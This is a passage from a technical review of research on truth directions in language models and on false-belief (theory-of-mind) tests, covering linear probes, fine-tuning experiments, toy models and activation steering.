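Joshi and colleagues first looked for signs of the grouping in Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, they recorded Alpaca's activations as it read the question, let it answer, and had another model judge whether the answer was truthful. They trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict that judgement from the activations on the question alone. On the other half, the best probe, at layer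 17, reached a weighted F1 score of about 65 percent. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are right with the share of cases it catches. The score was above chance in five of the six largest question categories.

So Alpaca's activations carry some information about whether the answer will be truthful before there is an answer. But the probe uses activations from the question, and somebody who asks why the COVID vaccine is so deadly probably thinks that it is. A typical reply in such a conversation would agree. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up style or false assumptions in the question. The probe's success is therefore good evidence that the model infers what kind of conversation it is in, but only indirect evidence about how it represents the vaccine.

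They next fine-tuned Alpaca, training it a little further on a small set of examples. One version learned truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions, another learned untruthful answers to the same questions, and two control versions learned answers from ordinary question sets. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers to questions not used in the fine-tuning, with 95 percent confidence margins.

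| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | BIG-bench misconceptions, judged by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO (control) | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

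A model can't learn about the climate from the fact that blood type has no influence on personality, so the improvement on unrelated questions suggests a general switch between kinds of source. A quarter as much fine-tuning data worked about as well, as expected if the switch already existed. The evidence in the last column is weaker, because truthful fine-tuning raised the score on a separate set of 83 misconceptions by only five points, well within the margins of error. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is the right answer to many TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain on that test may come from learning to contradict the question.

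To find out whether the grouping comes from the training text, the experimenters built an artificial world of arithmetic. Each operator has two interpretations. One operator might mean addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. They chose one interpretation at random and labelled it true. Four agents, A to D, wrote equations, each beginning with its agent's name. In the first version, A and B used the true interpretation of every operator 80 to 100 percent of the time, while C and D used it at most 20 percent of the time. In the second version, the agents used the true interpretation for different operators, so no agent was reliable overall.

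Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on each version, with 8 to 20 operators. They trained probes on half of the operators to predict, at the equals sign, whether the model's answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes did much better in the first version. The researchers also introduced four new agents whose equations covered only some of the operators. These agents ranged from untruthful about all three operators they had used to truthful about all three. The more truthful an agent had been, the higher the probability the model gave to the true answer for a fourth operator, but only if the training text had contained a reliable group.

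The experiment shows that a general probe for truth can depend on who agrees with whom in the training text, even when the label "true" is arbitrary. In the first version, the two groups are symmetric, so if the experimenters had swapped the labels "true" and "false", the training text would have had the same statistics and the probes would have worked equally well. The network had learned to tell two groups of agents apart, and one of them was the truthful group only because of the experimenters' random choice.

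### Why a truth direction lowers the loss

Real text contains clues to what kind of source it came from, such as formal wording, and in the arithmetic world the agents' names are the clues. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a truth direction could form without such clues. In their toy model, mentioned earlier, one forms as long as true and false statements cluster separately in the training text. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat.

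The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1 percent of the mentions were marked as certainly false, and two false mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support because the annotations record how an article presents an event, so a correct report that a strike did not take place also counts as a "false" mention.

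Their small artificial world makes the incentive easy to calculate. Each training text has four parts, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. By the time the model predicts the second answer, it has seen the first and can compare it with the answer it has memorised. If they match, both answers in the text are almost certainly correct.

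With N possible answers, where N is large, the average loss on the second answer in bits is

with the comparison: (1 − ρ) log₂ N

without the comparison: (1 − ρ) log₂ N − ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

A model that makes the comparison puts all its probability on the right answer in a truthful text and spreads it evenly across the answers in a random one, while a model that doesn't has to hedge in both. The difference is the uncertainty about which kind of text it is, which is 1 bit when half of the texts are truthful, 0.72 bits when 80 percent are, and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

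Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer makes the comparison. After the model has read a subject x and an answer y, attention adds up four contributions:

−α₁(x) + α₂(the subject that y belongs to) + β₁(the correct answer for x) − β₂(y)

After "The capital city of France" and "Paris", the first two terms both stand for France and the last two both stand for Paris. The terms in each pair have opposite signs, so they largely cancel. After "The capital city of France" and "Rome", the terms stand for France, Italy, Paris and Rome, and nothing cancels. The total is therefore a shorter vector for a true statement than for a false one.

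The next operation in the network, normalisation, divides the activations by their length. This length is smaller after a true statement, so the division leaves larger values and the network predicts the second answer more confidently. Normalisation also puts true and false statements on opposite sides of a plane, so a linear probe can separate them. The researchers proved that no linear probe could do so in this network without normalisation.

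They then trained a network of this kind with 512 subjects, 512 answers and 99 percent truthful texts, and let it learn all of its parameters. It memorised the correct answers within 1,000 training batches. For thousands of batches after that, it gave the memorised answer with near certainty even in random texts, where that answer was nearly always wrong. After about 7,500 batches, a truth direction appeared quite suddenly, and at roughly the same time the network became less confident in random texts. The direction still formed when 99.9 percent of the texts were truthful, though later. It did not form when all of the texts were truthful, because it would not have improved the network's predictions.

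Much of this carried over to ordinary sentences. Transformers with two, five or nine layers went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of factual sentences that were either both true or both false. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model they had not trained. Linear probes on its middle and late layers separated true sentences about people's languages from false ones with over 95 percent accuracy. The model was about 4.5 times less likely to give the correct answer to a question after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations at layer 11 along the truth direction made the correct answer more likely again, even after false sentences.

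These results fit the idea that a truth direction tracks how reliable the current text is. They don't show that Llama computes it by cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that it does. The toy model matters here mainly because it defines the "correct" answer for a subject as the one that the training text gives most often. If 60 percent of the texts about a subject repeated the same error and the rest gave the right answer, the toy network would probably memorise the error, and a correct statement would then register as a mismatch.

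### Telling truth from consensus

When most writers are right, a model that tracks common opinion, one that tracks reliable sources and one that tracks the world all give the same answers. Their answers differ only when people are wrong. The table shows which answer each would favour.

| Situation | Most frequent answer | Answer of reliable sources | Answer the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
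| The public is wrong and experts are right | Error | Truth | Truth |
| Everyone states the error, but their texts contain evidence against it | Error | Error | Truth |
| Everyone states the error and no text contains evidence against it | Error | Error | Error |

TruthfulQA tests the first situation, which rules out simple counting but can't separate expert opinion from truth. In the third, no predictor could do better than its sources, so a failure there isn't evidence for either side. The second situation is more informative, but a model could pass a test of it without refuting the opposing side, because the concession about Bayesian inference leads that side to predict much the same result.

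Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, deliberately created something close to the third situation. They wrote four matched collections of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents about why people use AI assistants. In one collection, users mostly want to help others; in another, they mostly want to exploit others; in the third, they pursue their own legitimate goals; and in the fourth, they just want to complete the task. Each collection had 12,358 training documents based on the same 1,625 scenarios. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each collection.

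The researchers fitted the truth direction on the original model, before any fine-tuning, using 354 statements about cities, 354 about Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. They then applied it unchanged to the four fine-tuned models. In each model, the claims of its own world lay further towards "true" than the claims of the other three worlds, and this result held when the researchers negated the claims.

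The four collections disagree about what users mostly want, so at least three are wrong about it. A direction that correctly sorts statements about cities therefore marked falsehoods as true in at least three of the four models. This is strong evidence that truth directions follow what the training text asserts. It is weaker evidence against the idea that predictors model the world, because the documents in each collection agreed with one another and described no events that would expose the falsehoods. A predictor that did model the world could have reached the same false conclusions from those documents.

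A small amount of text was enough to shift the models' answers. In a separate series, the fine-tuning text was 1 percent exploitative documents and 99 percent ordinary web text. The resulting models endorsed the claims of the exploitative world 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent after fine-tuning on web text alone. The web text probably contained little about what AI users want, so the fine-tuning text on that subject may still have been nearly unanimous.

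Historical text contains errors that researchers did not insert, and several groups have trained models only on writing from before a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares Talkie-1930 with several other models, including TypewriterLM, whose training text ends at 1913, and a small model whose text ends at 1875. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) takes a similar approach with classical Chinese.

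A test could fit a truth direction to Talkie-1930 using facts that have not changed, such as the locations of cities, and then apply it to errors of the period. Before 1930 most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, even though their own journals described matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic. This roughly fits the second situation in the table. In the 1920s biologists came to believe that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46. Little in the writing of the time would have allowed a reader to correct the count, so this example belongs in the third situation and would serve as a control. If the direction marked both errors as true, it would appear to measure consensus. If it marked as true both the claim that continents move and the count of 48 chromosomes, it would seem to reflect the evidence in the text.

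Either result would have other possible explanations. Alfred Wegener and his supporters had argued for moving continents in print, so a model that favoured the idea might only be repeating a minority viewpoint. A model that rejected it might be too weak to put the evidence together. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that the written record is a biased sample of what people thought, and that a model of past texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. It is also hard to guarantee that all the training text predates the cutoff, because old books can contain later prefaces and notes. Talkie-1930's loss per byte is 41 percent higher on writing from after its cutoff, which suggests that most later text was kept out, but some of that increase comes from new words and styles rather than new facts.

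An artificial corpus could avoid the problem of the minority viewpoint. Suppose that every document about a town states that its bridge can carry ten tonnes, while accident reports describe it collapsing under six-tonne carts, and no author concludes that the limit is lower. A model that predicts the accidents correctly, including those with unfamiliar loads, has learned the bridge's real limit from the text. An experimenter could then test where "The bridge can carry ten tonnes" falls along the model's truth direction. The sentence might still be classified as true, because every author in the corpus would agree with it. In that case, the model would represent and use the bridge's real limit, but the truth direction would measure what writers are willing to assert.

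## What false-belief tests of behaviour show

The arguments so far concern what training ought to reward. To see what models do, researchers have mostly used the Sally-Anne task, a children's test in which Anne moves Sally's marble from the basket to the box while Sally is away.

The right answer is the basket, where Sally left the marble, although it is no longer there. If Sally had watched the move, a child could correctly answer "the box" by thinking only about the marble. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a version that also asks where the object really is, because a child who had missed the move would say "basket" too. A child who answers "box" about the object and "basket" about Sally has kept the marble's real location separate from the location Sally believes it has.

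Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's original 1983 experiment used chocolate and two cupboards. None of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57 percent of those aged four to six and 86 percent of those aged six to nine, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

### What a pass leaves open

A language model might pass a false-belief test without representing the facts and the agent's belief separately. The Sally-Anne story is famous, so a model may have memorised how it ends. It may also repeat whichever place the text mentioned last. If the text states the belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", the model can copy the word. Hu and colleagues compare such cases with a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Psychologists use the mirror test to check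 whether an animal recognises its own reflection, and this robot would pass it without recognising itself.

A balanced set of stories rules out the cruder shortcuts. One set, published in 2023, has 12 plots, each in 16 versions. In one plot, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is out when she moves it in some versions and present in others. The last sentence begins either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David looks for the wine in the". The versions also vary which place the text mentions first and which it mentions last.

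| Way of answering | David misses the move | David sees the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow David's belief | Garage (right) | Fridge (right) |
| Say where the wine is now | Fridge (wrong) | Fridge (right) |
| Say where David put it | Garage (right) | Garage (wrong) |
| Repeat the last place mentioned | Right in half the versions | Right in half the versions |

Each shortcut scores 50 percent over the whole set, the same as guessing. A better shortcut is to answer with the old place if somebody leaves before the move, and the new place otherwise. It gets every answer in the set right, so only altered stories can expose it.

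Early studies disagreed over whether language models can track false beliefs. Michal Kosinski compared 11 models and found that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of his tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the study, so that models could not have memorised them. Tomer Ullman then took a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that this would change the character's belief. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on several tests, including false beliefs. Hu and colleagues think both sides can be right, because the favourable studies test whether a model's answers match people's, while the critical ones test whether it reaches them in the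 same way.

Newer models handle most such alterations, especially reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories following Ullman's principles and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. Nearly all of them still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower was in plain view, so Adu will see that it is gone as soon as he gets home. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Claude applied the right rule to the wrong set of perceived events, leaving out what Adu would see when he got home.

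The questions also show the model that somebody's belief matters. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, asked models how many levels of belief a question involved (what Anne thinks, what Anne thinks Beth thinks, and so on). GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, even on two benchmarks chosen for their difficulty. Ordinary text doesn't come with such a question, so a model predicting a novel has to work out that the next sentence about a character depends on something the character missed.

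Finally, a model could pass by keeping track of the right information without any special ability to reason about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, compared stories about outdated beliefs with stories about outdated photographs and with short Python programs in which a copied list keeps its old value after the original changes. Largely the same attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct affected the answer in all three. This matters a good deal for whether the model understands people, but less for this report, because the photograph stories also require the model to keep an old scene separate from the present one.

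### Forty-one open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the 192 stories on 41 models whose parameters are public. They did not ask the models questions. They let each model read a story up to its last word and compared the probabilities it gave to the two places:

log-odds = log p(old place) − log p(new place)

A positive value is correct if David missed the move, and a negative one if he saw it.

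The average accuracy was 56.4 percent, not far above guessing. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 percent, while people scored about 82.7 percent on the same stories. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher on average, though the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than the one with 32 billion. (Steele and colleagues report a sharper change, between 3 and 7 billion parameters, in whether models track what a character saw.)

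Trott and colleagues also asked how much of human performance could come from exposure to language alone. The log-odds of the best-matching model accounted for 26 percent of the variation in people's answers from story to story. For every model, whether the character had seen the move helped predict people's answers even after controlling for the log-odds. So these models had not learned from text everything that people use in the task. However, "language statistics" here covers anything a network can learn from text, which could include how to keep track of where the wine is, so the result doesn't show that the models relied on shallow associations between words.

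People and models both chose the old place more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the", and this effect of wording was about as large in people as in models. This is probably because a speaker who knows that David is right would normally say "David knows", so "thinks" suggests that he is wrong. A model can learn this from how people use the word.

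The effect can make a model look better at false beliefs than it is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same stories to 17 models and found that "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had seen the move. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. A benchmark made up only of false-belief stories would have shown only the improvement. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the OLMo models at least, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched those models' training text and did not find the stories.

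The stories also offer some evidence on whether models learn to report facts before beliefs. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in training. They added factual prompts such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". Accuracy on these prompts generally rose earlier than belief accuracy and ended higher. Belief accuracy rose above chance only late in pre-training, and only in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

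We would expect this order if a model needs a record of events to derive a belief, but it would also appear if belief questions were simply harder. The record also had odd faults. Rivière and colleagues asked about the character who moved the object and therefore always knew where it was. The 13-billion-parameter model's answers shifted towards the object's old location when the other character had missed the move, as if that character's ignorance also applied to the one who moved it.

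### Stories built to make models fail

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched for stories that models get wrong. Their program builds a story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody a fact. It records the state of the world and each character's beliefs after every action, so the correct answers don't depend on a language model's judgement. A search procedure extends the story three actions at a time, favouring versions that the target model answers with low accuracy. In some stories, somebody watches in secret or is too distracted to notice what happens.

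GPT-4o's lowest accuracy across 18 types of story was 9 percent, on stories in which objects move between containers and between rooms. Llama-3.1-70B's lowest was 0 percent, on stories in which objects move between containers and characters may peek or be distracted. The search had selected stories for each model because that model did badly on them. In a random sample of each model's selected stories, drawn from all the types, GPT-4o answered 61 percent of the belief questions correctly and Llama 57 percent.

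To find out what went wrong, Sclar and colleagues separated questions to which every character would give the same answer from questions on which characters differ. A model that could follow events but had trouble attributing beliefs should do well when everyone agrees. The models did worse:

| Model | Characters differ | Characters agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 31% |
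| Mixtral-8x7B | 45% | 26% |

Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at tracking events, which they need to do before they can track beliefs. That is probably a large part of the explanation. But even some questions that every character would answer the same way are about where somebody "thinks" an object is. That word makes models more likely to answer as if the person had a false belief, even when the person doesn't, and this error would look like a failure to track events.

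The training experiments also suggest that difficulty tracking events is only part of the problem. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters improved from 68 to 95 percent on an older false-belief benchmark after fine-tuning on the generated stories. The gain depended on including many stories in which characters' beliefs differ, since practice at following events was not enough by itself.

### Newer models

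GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and later models do considerably better. A test in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge affect one's estimate of what others believe. GPT-5 gave nearly 100 percent probability to the container that fitted the character's belief, whether or not it was given the object's real location. GPT-4o gave that container 43 percent without the real location and about 77 percent with it, the reverse of the human bias. Steele and colleagues found that frontier models made no errors on stories about what one character thinks another believes. Models of up to 32 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained gave the real colour instead.

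A harder test, in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), reverses the task. It adapts Sclar and colleagues' program to give the model a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't, and the model has to move people and objects until the goal is met. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, though people's results varied less between settings such as a hospital and a hotel. Producing a false belief was harder than producing a true one for every model and for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones. Part of the difference comes from the task itself, because producing a false belief requires hiding something from the character as well as showing them something.

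*Jev-ToM* (2026) reports much worse results for a recent model. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 65.0 percent on belief questions from the BigToM benchmark and 96.2 percent on its control questions. But GPT-3.5 scores 68.2 percent on the same belief questions, which suggests that the low score reflects the questions or the answer format more than the abilities of newer models. De Haan and colleagues use a corrected version of BigToM, noting that other researchers have found errors in the benchmark. Overall, the better recent models nearly always distinguish belief from reality in short, clearly worded stories. Their remaining errors come mostly from unusual details and from tasks that combine several beliefs.

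### Which way the errors run

If a model started from the facts and adjusted them for each character, one might expect its mistakes to favour the facts, as three-year-olds' mistakes do. Some mistakes fit this pattern. At the end of the first stage of pre-training, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored below chance on false-belief stories ending in phrases like "looks for the wine in the", so it usually chose the place where the wine really was. But sentences with "thinks" produce errors in the other direction, away from the facts. The wording of the sentences without "thinks" may also favour the real location. Some end "goes to get the book from the", and a character can get the book only from where it really is.

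The best-known evidence of facts intruding on beliefs comes from a different kind of test, which uses background facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark, which includes a task of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, and a model could get it right by copying from the prompt. The 2025 journal version covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief of this kind than a true one, and older models were 38.6 percent less likely. The models tended to correct the user instead.

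Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated this task with 10 open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones was 28 points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt".

Both extremes make some sense. "Remember" is normally factive, like "know", so telling somebody that they can't remember something that never happened is defensible. With "I seriously doubt", a model that checks the claim and finds it true is likely to answer that there is nothing to doubt. This lowers the score on true claims, because the question is about what the user doubts.

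Nguyen and Salim call this "task confusion", meaning that the model answers whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. In about 43 percent of a sample of answers, the model's written reasoning was mainly about whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these answers were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest. The prompts could have caused this difference, so Nguyen and Salim also told the models whether to check facts. The table shows accuracy on false claims, in percent.

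| Wording | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

So the models could usually report the user's belief, but checking whether the claim was true interfered with this. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, reducing attention from the answer to the claim raised accuracy on false claims from 59 to 71 percent and hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether the same claims were true. The other nine models showed little or no consistent improvement.

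### Facts first, or a habit of correcting people?

The KaBLE results fit better with a habit of correcting users than with the idea that models represent facts first and have to overcome them before they can report a belief. If the fact came first for every belief, it should interfere with Mary's beliefs about as much as with the user's. In the 2025 results, accuracy on "Mary believes that X" fell by only 1.6 percent in the newer models when X was false. It fell by 15.5 percent in the older models, which is harder to dismiss but still well under half of their drop for first-person beliefs.

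The user's confidence has a similar effect. The five largest models that Nguyen and Salim tested mostly acknowledged false beliefs that the user held with 80 percent confidence or less. At 100 percent, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. If the fact simply interfered with the answer, it should do so at 80 percent as well, but an assistant has more reason to correct someone who is certain of a falsehood. Suzgun and colleagues also suspected that the data used to train models to follow instructions were responsible.

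KaBLE shows that the model has some information about whether the claim is true, and that this information can affect an answer that should not depend on it. It cannot show that beliefs depend on facts, because the user states the belief and the model can repeat it without using any facts.

However, training to correct people can't explain all the errors that favour reality. OLMo 2 already preferred the wine's real location before any post-training, and post-training made it better at those stories. The pre-trained models that gave the real colour in Steele and colleagues' stories had no such training either. These cases are closer to what the facts-first view predicts, since the models had to derive the belief from events. But a model that failed to track what the character had missed would also give the real location, because it would treat the character's belief as up to date.

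## What probes find when a model reads about a mistaken character

When a model gives the wrong answer about a character's belief, it may have no record of the belief, or it may have one but not use it to produce the answer. Probes can help distinguish these cases.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang published the first detailed results in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). They took their stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The last sentence says either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't. Zhu and colleagues then added a statement, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk, and recorded the activations at the final token.

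Each text has a reality label, which records whether the statement is true of the milk, and a belief label, which records whether Noor would accept it. The labels agree if Noor saw the swap and differ if she didn't. She saw it in half of the stories, so a probe that has learned only the reality label gets the belief label right half of the time, the same as guessing.

The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every head for each label. They also trained a third set of probes to predict both labels at once. The table gives accuracies averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

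| What the probe predicts | Best head | Guessing | Layers of the ten best heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality label | 97.8% | 50% | 13–15 |
| Belief label | 78.3% | 50% | 10 |
| Both labels at once | 79.0% | 25% | 12–16 |

Many heads predicted the reality label well. Most heads did no better than guessing on the belief label, and only a small group in the middle layers did clearly better. DeepSeek-7B-Chat showed a similar bias towards reality. Mostly the same heads were useful on ToMi, an older benchmark with a different style of story, where a head's accuracy correlated at 0.86 with its accuracy on BigToM.

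The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from these results that the model represents the character's perspective and the reader's separately. The results support this in the weakest sense, since different probes can read the two labels. But the belief probe is wrong about one time in five, and it is not entirely clear what information it uses when it is right.

### Steering along the probe directions

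Zhu and colleagues next tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They picked the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their activations along a chosen direction while the model answered questions about what the character believes. The table shows Mistral's accuracy in percent. The last column counts a story only if the model answered both versions correctly.

| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
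| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The last direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs. It also transferred to ToMi, raising accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8 to 71.0 percent, and hardly changed the model's score on a general knowledge test.

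The third row is surprising. Pushing along the direction the belief probe found made no real difference, while pushing away from reality produced about half of the best improvement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for reality overpowers the signal for belief. The model may instead make little use of the belief direction, even though a probe can read it. Under either explanation, much of the benefit came from weakening the influence of the real state, which was causing most of Mistral's errors.

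DeepSeek's results look even more like a change of bias. Pushing along the best direction raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 percent but lowered its accuracy on true ones from 73 to 63 percent, and the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. With the push, DeepSeek gave the outdated answer more often but was not much better at distinguishing the cases where that answer was right.

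### Reality in the early layers, belief in the middle

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025, first posted in 2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended this work to 12 models. Six were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with and without post-training. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers used the same kind of BigToM texts but probed the running total after each layer instead of individual heads.

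Probe accuracy on the reality label rose to nearly 100 percent within the first layers, and rose faster in larger models. Accuracy on the belief label was very low in the early layers and rose only in the middle layers, to about 80 percent in Llama-2-13B and 60 percent in Pythia-12B.

Probes predicted the belief label more accurately in larger models and in post-trained ones. At each model's best layer, post-training added 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion. The gap between the two model families probably comes from training, because Llama-2 learned from nearly seven times as much text as the other family. Consistent with this, Rivière and colleagues found in behavioural tests that Pythia models of every size, trained on at most a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, performed at chance on false-belief stories.

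Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the texts in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement.
- They added a second statement, taken from a different story.
- They specified that the statement referred to the end of the story.
- They stated the character's initial belief, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

Only the last change, stating the initial belief, raised accuracy on the belief label. This makes sense because in half of the stories Noor still holds that belief at the end, so the model only has to find it in the text. The other three changes generally lowered accuracy, even the reminder about the end of the story, which the researchers had expected to help. Accuracy on the reality label stayed at about 95 percent or higher throughout.

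The team also built steering vectors by subtracting average activations on wrong answers from those on right ones. The vectors raised the rate at which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions of a story right from 47 to 91 percent. But they also improved every model's answers about control stories in which nothing relevant changed, so part of their effect may be to help models answer this kind of question in general.

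### What else the probes could be reading

A model with only 70 million parameters reached 95 percent on the reality label, which is odd because it is far too small to follow these stories reliably. The stories that Zhu and colleagues print may explain why. Healthy coral is damaged, ripe tomatoes are crushed, a projector loses power and an oyster turns out to be empty. Something always changes, usually for the worse, so the statement describing the worse state is nearly always true. A classifier could probably do well on the reality label by reading the final statement and ignoring the story.

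This would explain why the label is readable so early and why changes to the prompt hardly affect it. It would also mean that the early layers contain something much simpler than a record of the story's world. Training a probe on the statements alone would help check this, but neither team reports doing so.

The belief label has a different problem: in these stories, it depends only on whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. She accepts the true statement if she saw it and the false one if she missed it. A probe could therefore get every label right by combining these two facts, even if the model has no record of oat milk as the content of Noor's belief.

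The table shows how to tell the two apart. Its last two rows come from a version in which a musician starts playing nearby, Noor doesn't notice, and nobody swaps the milk.

| Event | Did Noor notice it? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? | Do "noticed" and "true" match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap | Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swap | Yes | Oat milk | No | No | No |
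| Swap | No | Almond milk | Yes | No | No |
| Swap | No | Oat milk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Music | No | Oat milk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Music | No | Almond milk | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, for instance, Noor noticed the swap but the statement is false, so the two answers differ and the last column is "no". The last two columns are the same for all four swap texts, so training and testing a probe on them can't show which one it has learned. The columns are opposite for the two music texts, so a probe that reads Noor's belief should still work, while one that reads the match should get both wrong. The music texts also expose a probe that has learned to label the changed state true, because in them the original state is the true one.

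BigToM already includes stories like this. Bortoletto and colleagues used them to check how their steering vectors affected answers, but neither they nor Zhu and colleagues tested their probes on these stories. Bortoletto and colleagues did run controls which showed that their probes were not just memorising noise. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, and probes on a compressed version of the activations kept most of their accuracy. But shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the match and the belief, so it can't show which of the two the original probes detected.

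If the activations held "she saw it" and "it is true" only as two separate signals, a linear probe could be right about at most three of the four swap texts, or 75 percent. This is because a linear probe adds up signals. If Noor missed the swap, changing the statement from oat to almond has to lower the probe's score. If the statement is "oat milk", changing "missed" to "saw" also has to lower it. Making both changes would then lower the score even further, although Noor does believe the milk is almond when she has seen the swap. Probes on Zhu and colleagues' ten best heads all beat 75 percent, though by less than four points. So the model has probably combined the two signals by this stage, into either a belief or a match.

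Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer, which were more accurate overall. These probes are harder to interpret because they can combine the two signals themselves.

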